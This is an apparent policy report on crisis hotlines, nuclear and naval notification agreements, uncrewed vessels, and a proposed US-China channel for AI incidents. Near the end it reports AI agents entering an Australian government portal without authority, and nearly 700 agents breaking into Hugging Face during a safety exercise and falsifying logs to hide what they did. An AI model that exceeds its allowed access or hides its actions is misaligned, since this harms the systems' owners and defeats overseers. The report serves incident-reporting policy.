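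CATALINK is a proposed crisis communication system that many states could share and that is meant to keep working under attack. IST and its partners are developing it with money from the German and Swiss foreign ministries. Its network, ROCCS, is a mesh in which each station can pass on messages for the others, so if one station or cable fails, the message takes another route. Steins describes a version that would combine satellites, ground stations and slow but robust radio relays, and would work without GPS or the internet. CATALINK would supplement the existing hotlines.

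As with warning sensors, the extra routes help most if they fail independently. Three independent routes that each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a crisis would all fail in one crisis in a thousand. But a single fault could disable all three if they shared a satellite or power supply.

A shared system could also give China a way to reach Britain and France without negotiating two more lines. All five states would have to trust the equipment, because no nuclear-armed state will send its most sensitive messages through a system that a rival might have tampered with. A workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* recommended bringing in Russian and Chinese engineers and using their advice in the design. It also recommended exploring satellite constellations, citing Starlink as an example of the technology rather than as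 the proposed supplier. A state might reasonably object to a network that depended on one American company.

The project was still seeking support in February 2026, when it held a workshop in Geneva. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Reinvigorating Crisis Communications in an Era of Emerging Technologies* (2026) came out of that workshop. None of the five nuclear-weapon states is publicly known to have adopted the project.

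CATALINK would not have made Beijing take Austin's call or India admit its mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, an account of another workshop, acknowledges that even the most resilient military link will fail if one party hesitates to respond. It recommends building relationships beforehand and naming people who already have authority to speak.

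Steins proposes that a neutral working group draft voluntary rules for hotlines, including promises to answer at any hour and not to use the line for threats. The ban on threats looks hard to sustain, since leaders from Kosygin to Carter found the hotline useful for making them, and a clear threat can be safer than a vague one. The promise to answer is more realistic, particularly if it only requires a duty officer to write down a message and confirm receipt. A government could then refuse meetings and ministers' calls in protest and still receive a warning it might need.

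## Notification duties and rules for military encounters

A notification duty commits a government in advance to send a message whenever a listed event happens, whereas a hotline leaves the government to decide during the crisis whether to send one. Rules of conduct are meant to prevent some of those events. Washington and Moscow negotiated most of the important agreements of both kinds between 1971 and 1989, and several are still in force.

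### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The Accidents Measures Agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the American-Soviet negotiations on nuclear weapons that began in 1969. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, both delegations were concerned about accidental war and set up a working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident, while a second group worked on the hotline. The two governments signed the agreement on 30 September 1971, and it has no end date.

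Each side must notify the other immediately of:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon;
- unidentified objects that its missile-warning systems detect;
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

These duties apply only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Each side must also notify the other in advance of missile launches that go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. After an accident, the side that owns the weapon must try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. The two sides send urgent messages over the hotline.

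Each government decides for itself whether an event could create a risk of war, so the duty to notify is easiest to avoid when the event is embarrassing. After NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, an American lawyer could have argued that a simulated attack on a screen was not an object detected by a sensor, and that there was no risk of war because the officers had quickly dismissed it. Both arguments are defensible, but the Soviet leadership plainly wanted an explanation.

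The clause on interference would probably cover an AI agent that had accidentally entered a warning network. But it requires only the state that detects the agent to give notice, not the state that deployed it.

France reached a similar agreement with the Soviet Union through an exchange of letters in July 1976, and Britain reached one in October 1977. Both texts are shorter than the American one and deal mainly with accidents involving each side's own weapons. China has no published agreement of this kind with the United States, Britain or France.

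### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies followed each other's ships closely in the 1960s and often behaved recklessly. Pedrozo (2012) lists low passes by aircraft, ships deliberately bumping each other and mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to naval staffs having a practical discussion away from political attention. The US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

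*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the main rules of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships must remain "well clear" of each other to avoid the risk of collision, and must not hinder the other side's formations or flight operations. A ship on surveillance must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching. Neither side may simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other, or shine lights at the bridge of the other's ships. Ships must signal what they are doing, and each side must give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger others at sea. A 1973 protocol also bans simulated attacks on non-military ships.

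The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to commanders, explains how this works in practice. The two navies share a table of coded signals for messages that the international code lacks. A ship first sends the group YV1 to show that it is using this table, then sends the signal, by flag, lamp or radio. On the radio, a U.S. ship addresses the other as "Russian warship" and may speak plain English if safety requires it. The rules cover submarines only on the surface, so they don't apply to the underwater tracking that worried Posen.

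The agreement sets no minimum distance. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Moscow has long wanted fixed distances, and the US Navy has always refused, preferring the general collision rules. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement had none. The American position suits experienced captains, who can judge what is safe in a given sea, and a fixed limit might encourage them to go right up to the limit. But a limit would make violations much easier to prove.

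After an incident, each navy passes information to the other through a naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy. The US Navy tells its staff not to describe these exchanges as diplomatic protests. The ship sends a detailed report within 15 working days, preferably with video, which the Navy considers by far the most convincing evidence. The two navies then discuss the incidents at a yearly review.

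*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how that review survived a serious test in 1980. A few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to complain, and that if it were postponed, Moscow might claim the United States had breached the agreement.

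The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual entertainment outside the capital. Their Soviet hosts kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The meetings continued in this plainer style, and in 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said they had worked very well. When the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

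Pedrozo goes further, writing that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct for forty years. That is too generous, given the *Harlan County* incident. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft also flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic. Lehman said more modestly in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summary of the agreement. The agreement was probably one cause, though the two navies had also gained experience of operating near each other.

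The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO members with their own versions of the agreement, including Britain (1986) and France (1989).

The 1972 rules apply only outside territorial waters. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships inside waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. The two countries were already discussing how to avoid confrontations on land and in territorial waters. Those talks led to the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1989), which covers accidental entry into the other's territory, harmful use of lasers, and interference with command networks. It also lets the two sides name "special caution areas", where their forces must stay in contact.

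The clause on command networks fits the stray AI agent better than the 1971 agreement does. As Raynova summarises it, a party that detects harmful interference may notify the other side's personnel, who must quickly stop it if they find that their own activities are the cause. Neither side has to prove intent or admit to espionage first. But the clause covers only interference that could cause harm or damage, so a government could argue that it does not apply to an agent quietly copying files.

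### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and launch notices

In September 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), which began work the following year in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Every day, their staff exchange routine notices required by treaties. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the staff also contact each other every two hours to test the line and sometimes send messages that no treaty requires. They argue that the centres have helped reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, but acknowledge that this contribution is hard to measure. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, which relied heavily on the centres.

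The launch-notification agreement of 31 May 1988 gave the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers one of their main jobs. Its preamble, which FAS reproduces, refers to the 1971 agreement and to the danger of "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". Under the 1971 rules, a government had to judge whether a missile was heading in the other's direction. The 1988 agreement removed the need for that judgment by requiring each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

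Giving notice of a missile test takes very little effort, and it gives early-warning officers the innocent explanation that the Americans lacked during the Soviet exercise of March 1980. One announced missile on a known course would be poor cover for a large first strike, though a government could try to disguise an attack as a test.

China and Russia signed their own notification agreement in October 2009, covering ballistic missiles and space rockets, and extended it by ten years in December 2020. China has no such agreement with the United States. In the P5 Process, the five states have discussed a scheme that would cover all of them.

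In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to use the NRRCs for cyber incidents as well, so that one government could ask about an attack that seemed to come from the other's territory before deciding how to respond. In the best-known case, American press reports say the Obama administration used the channel on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the US presidential election, and they describe the Russian reply as noncommittal.

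The message arrived, but it was an accusation, which is harder to verify than a launch notice. The recipient of a launch notice can check it against its own satellites. Russia denied responsibility for the hacking, and American officials could not prove their case without exposing their intelligence sources. By late October, the hackers had already released most of the stolen emails. The 2013 arrangement would probably work better for an attack by criminals or a third country, because the government receiving the message might want to help.

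### Notices that failed

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks before. The notice reached officials in Moscow but not the crews of Russia's early-warning radars, who saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

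Some writers call this the closest the world has come to nuclear war by mistake. Others doubt that Russian commanders took the threat so seriously, and Yeltsin had political reasons to tell a dramatic story. Norway had done its duty by giving notice, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The 1988 agreement would not have helped, because it covers American and Soviet strategic missiles, not a Norwegian research rocket. The NRRCs' two-hourly test would not have found the fault either, since it checks the line between the capitals, and the break was somewhere between a Moscow office and a radar station. A better test would occasionally check with the radar crew that notices were reaching them.

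The 1995 scare helped lead to a more ambitious plan in 1998, when the American and Russian presidents agreed to share data from their warning systems so that each side could check an alarm against the other's sensors. The two countries tried this at the end of 1999, when both governments feared that the change to the year 2000 would confuse their computers. Russian officers worked alongside American officers for several weeks at a temporary centre in Colorado, where they reportedly saw Russia fire short-range missiles at Chechnya.

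The trial went well, and in June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. It never opened. Officials argued over who would pay Russian taxes on the equipment and who would be liable for accidents, and the dispute over American missile defences later undermined the project.

This was a real loss, although Russian officers in a crisis would have trusted American data no more than any other American denial. The data would have been much more useful for recognizing a fault like the one Petrov faced in 1983, if the fault occurred in calm conditions, or for interpreting a launch by a third country such as Norway.

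A different kind of failure occurred in February 2022, when Ukraine asked Russia to explain the troops massing on its border. Ukraine made the request under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures. To clear up misunderstandings, the document lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity. Raynova notes that the answer is due within 48 hours, after which the first state can request a meeting within another 48. Russia had no interest in clearing up a misunderstanding and did not give the explanation. It invaded less than two weeks later.

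### American and Chinese rules at sea

In January 1998, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed an agreement on military maritime safety. FAS lists it beside the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the two are only slightly similar, because the 1998 agreement set up regular consultations without setting rules for ships or aircraft. It did not prevent the EP-3 collision three years later.

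The two ministries agreed on rules for encounters between ships in a November 2014 memorandum and added a section on aircraft in 2015. The rules draw on the international collision regulations and on a code that Pacific navies had adopted earlier in 2014. Under them, ships should keep a safe distance, communicate early and avoid simulated attacks. The memorandum is not legally binding.

The United States and China each say they follow these rules and the other does not. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the USS *Decatur* near a reef that China holds in the South China Sea. The US Navy called the manoeuvre unsafe, and China replied that the American ship had entered its waters without permission. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China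 blamed the American patrols for these encounters.

The United States and China disagree about whether American ships should be near China's coast at all. In 1972 the Soviet navy operated worldwide and wanted the same freedom on the high seas as the American navy, so the two could concentrate on how to use that freedom safely. China wants American forces to stay away from its coast, so it objects to rules that make patrols safer for the same reason it objects to hotlines.

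Pedrozo opposed a binding American-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement before the 2014 rules existed. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, a summary of his case, notes that China often harasses others with coast guard ships, cargo ships and fishing trawlers, which the agreement would not cover. This is his most practical objection, although negotiators could name such vessels in a new text. He also says the collision regulations already cover the problem. But according to the US Navy instruction, these regulations do not fully account for surveillance, and no internationally recognised rules existed for encounters between aircraft and ships. The collision regulations also provide no yearly meeting where two navies can review each other's videos.

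Under their 1998 agreement, China and the United States hold a meeting where officers can discuss a particular collision or near miss, unless Beijing cancels it in protest. The meeting has not settled the dispute over patrols.

### What still works in 2026

The United States and Russia used to exchange many of their notifications under New START, more than 25,000 in all. When Russia suspended its participation, the United States withheld most of its own treaty notifications in response. Both said they would still give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

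Russia went beyond that agreement on 21 November 2024 by sending a warning through the NRRC about 30 minutes before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed the warning. Russia had no duty to announce the launch because the missile was of intermediate range, but it could have looked like the start of a nuclear attack. The day before, Peskov had said that the presidents' secure line was not in use. Moscow still found it useful to have an office that could send a short factual message during a war, when the leaders were barely speaking.

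| Arrangement | What the states exchange | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russia, 1971 | Notice of nuclear accidents and unexplained warnings | In force without an end date; any use is secret |
| US–Russia, 1972 | Incident reports and a yearly review | Still in force; no public confirmation that the reviews continue |
| US–Russia, 1988 | Notice of missile launches | Did not lapse with New START, so notices should continue |
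| US–Russia, New START | Notices about missiles, bombers and inspections | Ended |
| China–Russia, 2009 | Notice of missile and space launches | Within its ten-year extension; traffic is not public |
| US–China, 1998 and 2014 | Yearly review and rules for encounters | Reviews continue; compliance disputed |

### Why some agreements lasted

The agreements that lasted all followed a recent scare that officers on both sides remembered, such as the ship bumping of the 1960s. They required little sacrifice, since neither side had to give up a ship or a missile test. Professional staff ran them, with enough independence to keep meeting while their governments quarrelled. The staff also used them all the time, so nobody had to learn the procedure in an emergency.

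The failures suggest how much each of these conditions matters. The Joint Data Exchange Center followed a scare and had a successful trial, but it needed a building, equipment and a legal agreement on who would pay for damage. The Norwegian notice required few resources, but nobody had practised passing it to the radar operators. The American-Chinese rules also require few resources and the two navies review them regularly, yet the disputes continue. This suggests that both sides must also accept the activity they are trying to make safe.

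These cases are few, and most involve the same two countries. Washington and Moscow may have behaved carefully for other reasons, above all fear of nuclear war, and the agreements may have lasted because of that care. Lehman's examples of practices that changed after a review are the best evidence that the agreements themselves contributed to the careful behavior.

### An uncrewed vessel meets a warship

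Suppose an American uncrewed vessel is watching a Russian destroyer in the Norwegian Sea, far outside territorial waters. It steers itself and reports by satellite to an officer ashore. The satellite link fails, and soon afterwards the vessel turns towards the destroyer. They are about two nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots, so they will meet in about six minutes.

This vessel may not count as a warship under the 1972 agreement because it has no crew, and the agreement defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and the disciplined crew aboard. Washington could class it as a naval auxiliary, which the agreement also covers, and mark it accordingly. If it were instead a contractor's non-military ship, the 1973 protocol would protect it from harassment, but according to the US Navy instruction it would have no duty to use the special signals. Moscow could therefore reasonably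 say that it did not know which rules the vessel was following.

Britain and Russia have already dealt with part of this problem. A protocol to their 1986 agreement (UK government, 2021) removes the word "manned" from one definition, apparently so that the rules also cover uncrewed aircraft. It also adds a provision for approaches within 20 cables, or two nautical miles, the same distance as in this example.

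The American vessel must keep clear because it is the one on surveillance. It has to avoid both a collision and manoeuvres that would "embarrass" the destroyer. A human captain has some idea of what that means, but a programmer would need to turn it into a distance and a speed, so the Russian preference for fixed distances makes more sense here than it did in 1972. The destroyer also has to follow the collision regulations and cannot hold its course until the two ships hit.

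Both ships should signal their intentions. The destroyer's captain calls "U.S. warship" on the radio and asks what the vessel is doing. Normally the officer ashore could reply through the vessel's radio, but the link has failed, so nobody hears the call. Software might recognise the question and send a recorded answer. It could at least show the standard signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre as required, two red lights at night or two black balls by day. That would tell the captain that something was wrong, although a vessel still turning under power may not look disabled.

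The destroyer may not aim its guns at the vessel as a threat, and the vessel has no crew to intimidate. The captain might prefer to jam the vessel's communications, but the US Navy instruction lists intentional interference with communications among the acts that the amended agreement prohibits. This ban matters more than it would with a crewed ship, because jamming would cut the vessel off from the only person who could stop it. The agreement still allows the captain to defend his ship if he believes the vessel is about to ram it.

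The United States is responsible after such an incident, because the 1989 agreement places its duties on the two governments and makes no exception for software. Identifying the responsible person is harder. The agreement defines a commander as the individual with authority to command a ship or unit and does not say that this person must be aboard, so the officer ashore would fit the definition even if he had lost contact.

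The naval attaché would then receive the American account, which could be unusually good because the vessel would have recorded its position, video and perhaps what led the software to make each turn. But the US Navy might not want to reveal how the software worked, and its engineers might need weeks to explain the turn. The Navy could therefore send a useful first message before it knew the cause, saying that the vessel was American and that nobody had ordered the turn. The two sides could discuss the remaining questions at the yearly review, if each brought an engineer as well as its admirals.

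Most of the 1972 rules would work in this encounter if both governments agreed that they applied. The gaps are specific enough that a short protocol could fill them, like the one the two navies negotiated in 1973. It could define uncrewed vessels as ships, require them to carry a distinctive light or radio identification, and name the office that answers for them at any hour. Above all, it should specify what a vessel does when it loses its link, such as slowing down, turning away from nearby warships and showing the agreed signal. A foreign captain could then tell from a vessel's behavior whether it had lost its link or was hostile.

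Past encounters suggest that states are willing to interfere with uncrewed craft. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider near the Philippines while the crew of the American ship operating it asked for it back by radio. China returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The two countries' defence ministers spoke the next day. Neither incident escalated, probably in part because nobody was hurt. But pilots who expect a mild response may take more risks, and may eventually take them near an armed craft.

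### The proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS, proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous military systems behave around other countries' forces, mainly at sea and in the air, and states could use it to exchange information after an incident. They wanted to make the systems more predictable and to reduce uncertainty about whether a human had intended what a machine did.

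The model is attractive because it would not limit how many autonomous systems a state could build, so no armed force would have to give up an advantage. No one would have to inspect secret software either, because other ships could see whether a vessel had kept its distance. The agreement would address accidents that leave time for an explanation.

It also faces serious objections. The 1972 rules restrained captains partly because their own crews would suffer in a collision, and that incentive disappears when a ship has no crew. An update can also change the behaviour of a whole fleet of drones overnight, long before the next yearly review, whereas a crew's habits change slowly. Pedrozo's point about proxies applies too, because a state that now uses fishing boats to harass its neighbours could use cheap unmarked drones and deny owning them.

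The greatest difficulty is establishing intent. Kahn (2022) notes in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* that after a failure it may be hard to tell whether an action was planned, particularly if the state using the system does not understand it well. A government could exploit this by blaming its software for a deliberate provocation. The best answer is to make the owner responsible for what the craft does, whatever the cause. The 1972 agreement already works much like this, because the two navies discuss what a ship did and how to stop it happening again. A government that kept reporting the same malfunction would soon look dishonest or incompetent.

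A distant observer also cannot tell whether software or a remote pilot is steering an uncrewed craft. If an agreement covered only "autonomous" systems, states would therefore disagree about which craft it applied to. It would be better to cover all uncrewed craft.

Kahn, writing about AI in nuclear forces, warns that rigid rules set too early may turn out to be unsuitable or even destabilising, and prefers informal declarations that states can revise. Her argument is less persuasive for ships, because a rule about keeping clear of a destroyer does not depend on what kind of software is steering, and the navies revised their 1972 agreement after a year.

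The proposal appears to need few resources compared with the older agreements, and naval staffs could run it. But there has been no scare on the scale of the 1960s to create pressure for it, since governments have lost only machines in the incidents so far. The parties to a new treaty among many states would also lack the habit of regular meetings. Adding uncrewed craft to the existing agreements would avoid that problem. At their next yearly review, the American and Chinese navies could start with lost-link behaviour, meaning what a craft does when it loses contact with its operators. This would not require either side to concede anything about where the other's ships may sail.

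## A channel for reporting AI incidents

A warship's crew can at least see a foreign uncrewed vessel turn towards them, but an AI agent that strays into a foreign computer network may go unnoticed for weeks. When somebody finds it, the victim may know more about it than the government of the country it came from. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government devoted only one sentence of its published text to the channel, so most of the details that would make it useful are still unsettled.

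### The agreement of 25 September 2026

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, that the White House and the State Department treated them as a specialised matter of managing risk, and that the meeting produced no agreement. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another meeting. Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

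Trade negotiators led by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng then worked out the arrangement at meetings in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said the two men had set up the AI dialogue under the existing trade consultation mechanism and had already held a first session. Bessent had said that the plan included an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reports that on 24 September a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this.

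The leaders approved the package the next day, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts. In the American text, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together.

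"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, and there would be few incidents to report if the channel covered only those systems. The two governments evidently mean something broader, but neither has defined the term.

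China had wanted a broader, multilateral approach to governing AI. A reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the new mechanism was closer to the American idea of a limited warning arrangement. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main forum but that China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. A limited arrangement is probably better for preventing a crisis. The agreements on incidents at sea and missile launches lasted partly because they required little of either side.

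### What the texts leave open

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether "incident" includes a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. A crash would concern finance ministries, while an intrusion would concern intelligence agencies and possibly the armed forces.

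The Hungarian report Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) says that earlier talks concerned incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Loss of control over AI agents is much closer than the spread of weapons capabilities to the accidents that could cause unintended escalation.

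It is also unknown which offices would be at each end of the channel. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He lead the dialogue, but neither is likely to answer a call in the middle of the night about an AI agent in a power company's network. The 2024 Geneva talks included more suitable bodies. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry was in charge, but the cyberspace regulator and the science and industry ministries also took part. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the US international broadcaster VOA that he expects the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions.

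Neither government gave a start date or said whether the channel covers military systems. Xinhua lists the promised military memorandum on crisis communication separately from the eight outcomes, so Beijing may expect an incident involving a military drone or cyber unit to go through military contacts. Neither text requires that, however, and an incident may involve both civilian and military systems. A civilian company's AI agent could enter a military network, or an armed force could be using a civilian company's model.

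### The Shenzhen meeting and the following weeks

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

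The published results were more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that the United States had not published its own account by the day after the meeting. When a reporter asked Trump what minimal safeguards for AI would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

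On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding concerns how each country runs its own forces and does not help either report an accident to the other.

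By early December neither government had announced that the channel was open, named its operators or confirmed a November session of the dialogue. Officials may have held one without announcing it, since Bessent was with Trump in Shenzhen. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the summit would be their fourth meeting of the year.

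Ten weeks of silence does not necessarily mean the plan has failed. In 1963 Washington and Moscow took about ten weeks to open their hotline after signing the memorandum. But that memorandum already specified the route and equipment, so engineers only had to install them. The AI channel has no published specification, and its hardest problems are not technical.

### Eighty-four days in the Australian case

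On 18 June 2026, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI opened files on an Australian government health portal. The government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. No comparable case between the United States and China is public, so this delay is the best available measure of how slow such a report can be.

The conditions were favourable. Australia is a close American ally, the portal was civilian, and Australian officials had no reason to think the United States was attacking them. Fear of retaliation therefore cannot explain the delay. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so a notice as slow as Australia's would have arrived more than two months after such a crisis ended.

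The two dates do not show what caused the 84-day delay. If OpenAI needed most of that time to notice what its agent had done, the remedy is better monitoring, but if it knew early and spent weeks deciding whom to tell, the remedy is a legal duty to report. A channel between governments would not have helped in either case, because it can only carry information that a government already has.

### Detection and domestic reporting

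Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. In another 2026 case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. According to VOA's summary of the reporting, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

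The victim is likely to notice first in many cases, because it sees unauthorised activity in its network while the owner may see an agent that appears to be working on its assigned task. The channel should therefore let either government begin the exchange, so that Beijing could ask about an American agent before Washington knew that anything was wrong. A military unit might more easily detect a problem with its own vessel or aircraft, since its operators would notice a lost link or a change of course, but they could easily miss an agent that had moved from one network to another.

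The company or unit must then tell its own government. Triolo thinks both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing laws require only some of this reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt or killed, so the act probably wouldn't cover an agent that only opened files abroad. The state's emergency office would also have to pass the report to Washington.

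Chinese rules in force since November 2025 set much shorter deadlines, giving operators of critical networks as little as an hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. But these rules deal mainly with attacks on the operator's own network, so China would need a different rule to cover a Chinese developer whose AI agent had entered an American network.

The most useful domestic rule would require companies to report what an AI agent did before anyone had assessed the damage. For example, a company could have a day to report that one of its agents had entered a foreign government's system without permission. The day should start when the company first has good reason to suspect this, because lawyers can take weeks to confirm it. Armed forces would need a similar internal order that also allowed them to send a short unclassified version of the report to whichever office runs the channel.

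### Attribution and the threshold for a report

The sending government next has to establish whose system it was and whether anyone ordered what it did. It is often easier for the victim to ask whose system it was and for the owner to answer, since the owner can compare the times and addresses with its own records. Even the owner may find it hard to tell whether anyone ordered the action. For example, an engineer may have told an agent to collect data without intending it to take the data from a foreign ministry.

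Models that anyone can download complicate this further. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the channel as covering serious incidents that involve each country's models. If a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it against an American hospital, Beijing might have no record of the attack and no way to stop it. A duty based on who was running the agent would be more workable than one based on the model's country of origin. For a downloaded model, a government could still usefully say that it had checked and found no sign that its own agencies were involved.

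The experts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds for telling the other government. For Triolo, the threshold is met when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian case would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

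A harm threshold would keep the number of messages low, but it would let a government decide that an embarrassing event did not qualify, as the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents does. Harm may also be a poor measure of escalation risk. An agent that sat silently in a missile-warning network would have damaged nothing, but finding it would be more alarming than finding one that had crashed a shopping site.

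Access alone would be too low a threshold for reporting if agents often enter unimportant systems, because officers who receive hundreds of trivial notices will stop reading them carefully. A list of protected systems could solve most of this problem. Any unauthorised entry into military, nuclear, power, water or hospital networks would require an immediate report, even if it caused no harm, and the two sides could discuss other incidents at a regular meeting. NORAD's conferences worked similarly, with senior people joining only for the few serious cases.

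Governments would have to keep such a list general, because a detailed one would show the other side which networks they valued most. The list would not need internal addresses, since an agent's owner can recognise a hospital or a military command without them.

### The message and the reply

The first message should be short enough for a duty officer to send without a minister's approval. It could say that an AI system has acted without authority, when this began, which kind of network it may have reached, whether the operator has halted it, and whom to call. The operator's state can explain the cause later, as India could have done after its stray missile launch in 2022.

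An early message may be wrong. A company may report that it has halted an agent when copies are still running elsewhere, and the receiver would then take the continuing activity as proof of a lie. It is safer to say "the operator has ordered a halt and is checking whether it worked" than "the system is off".

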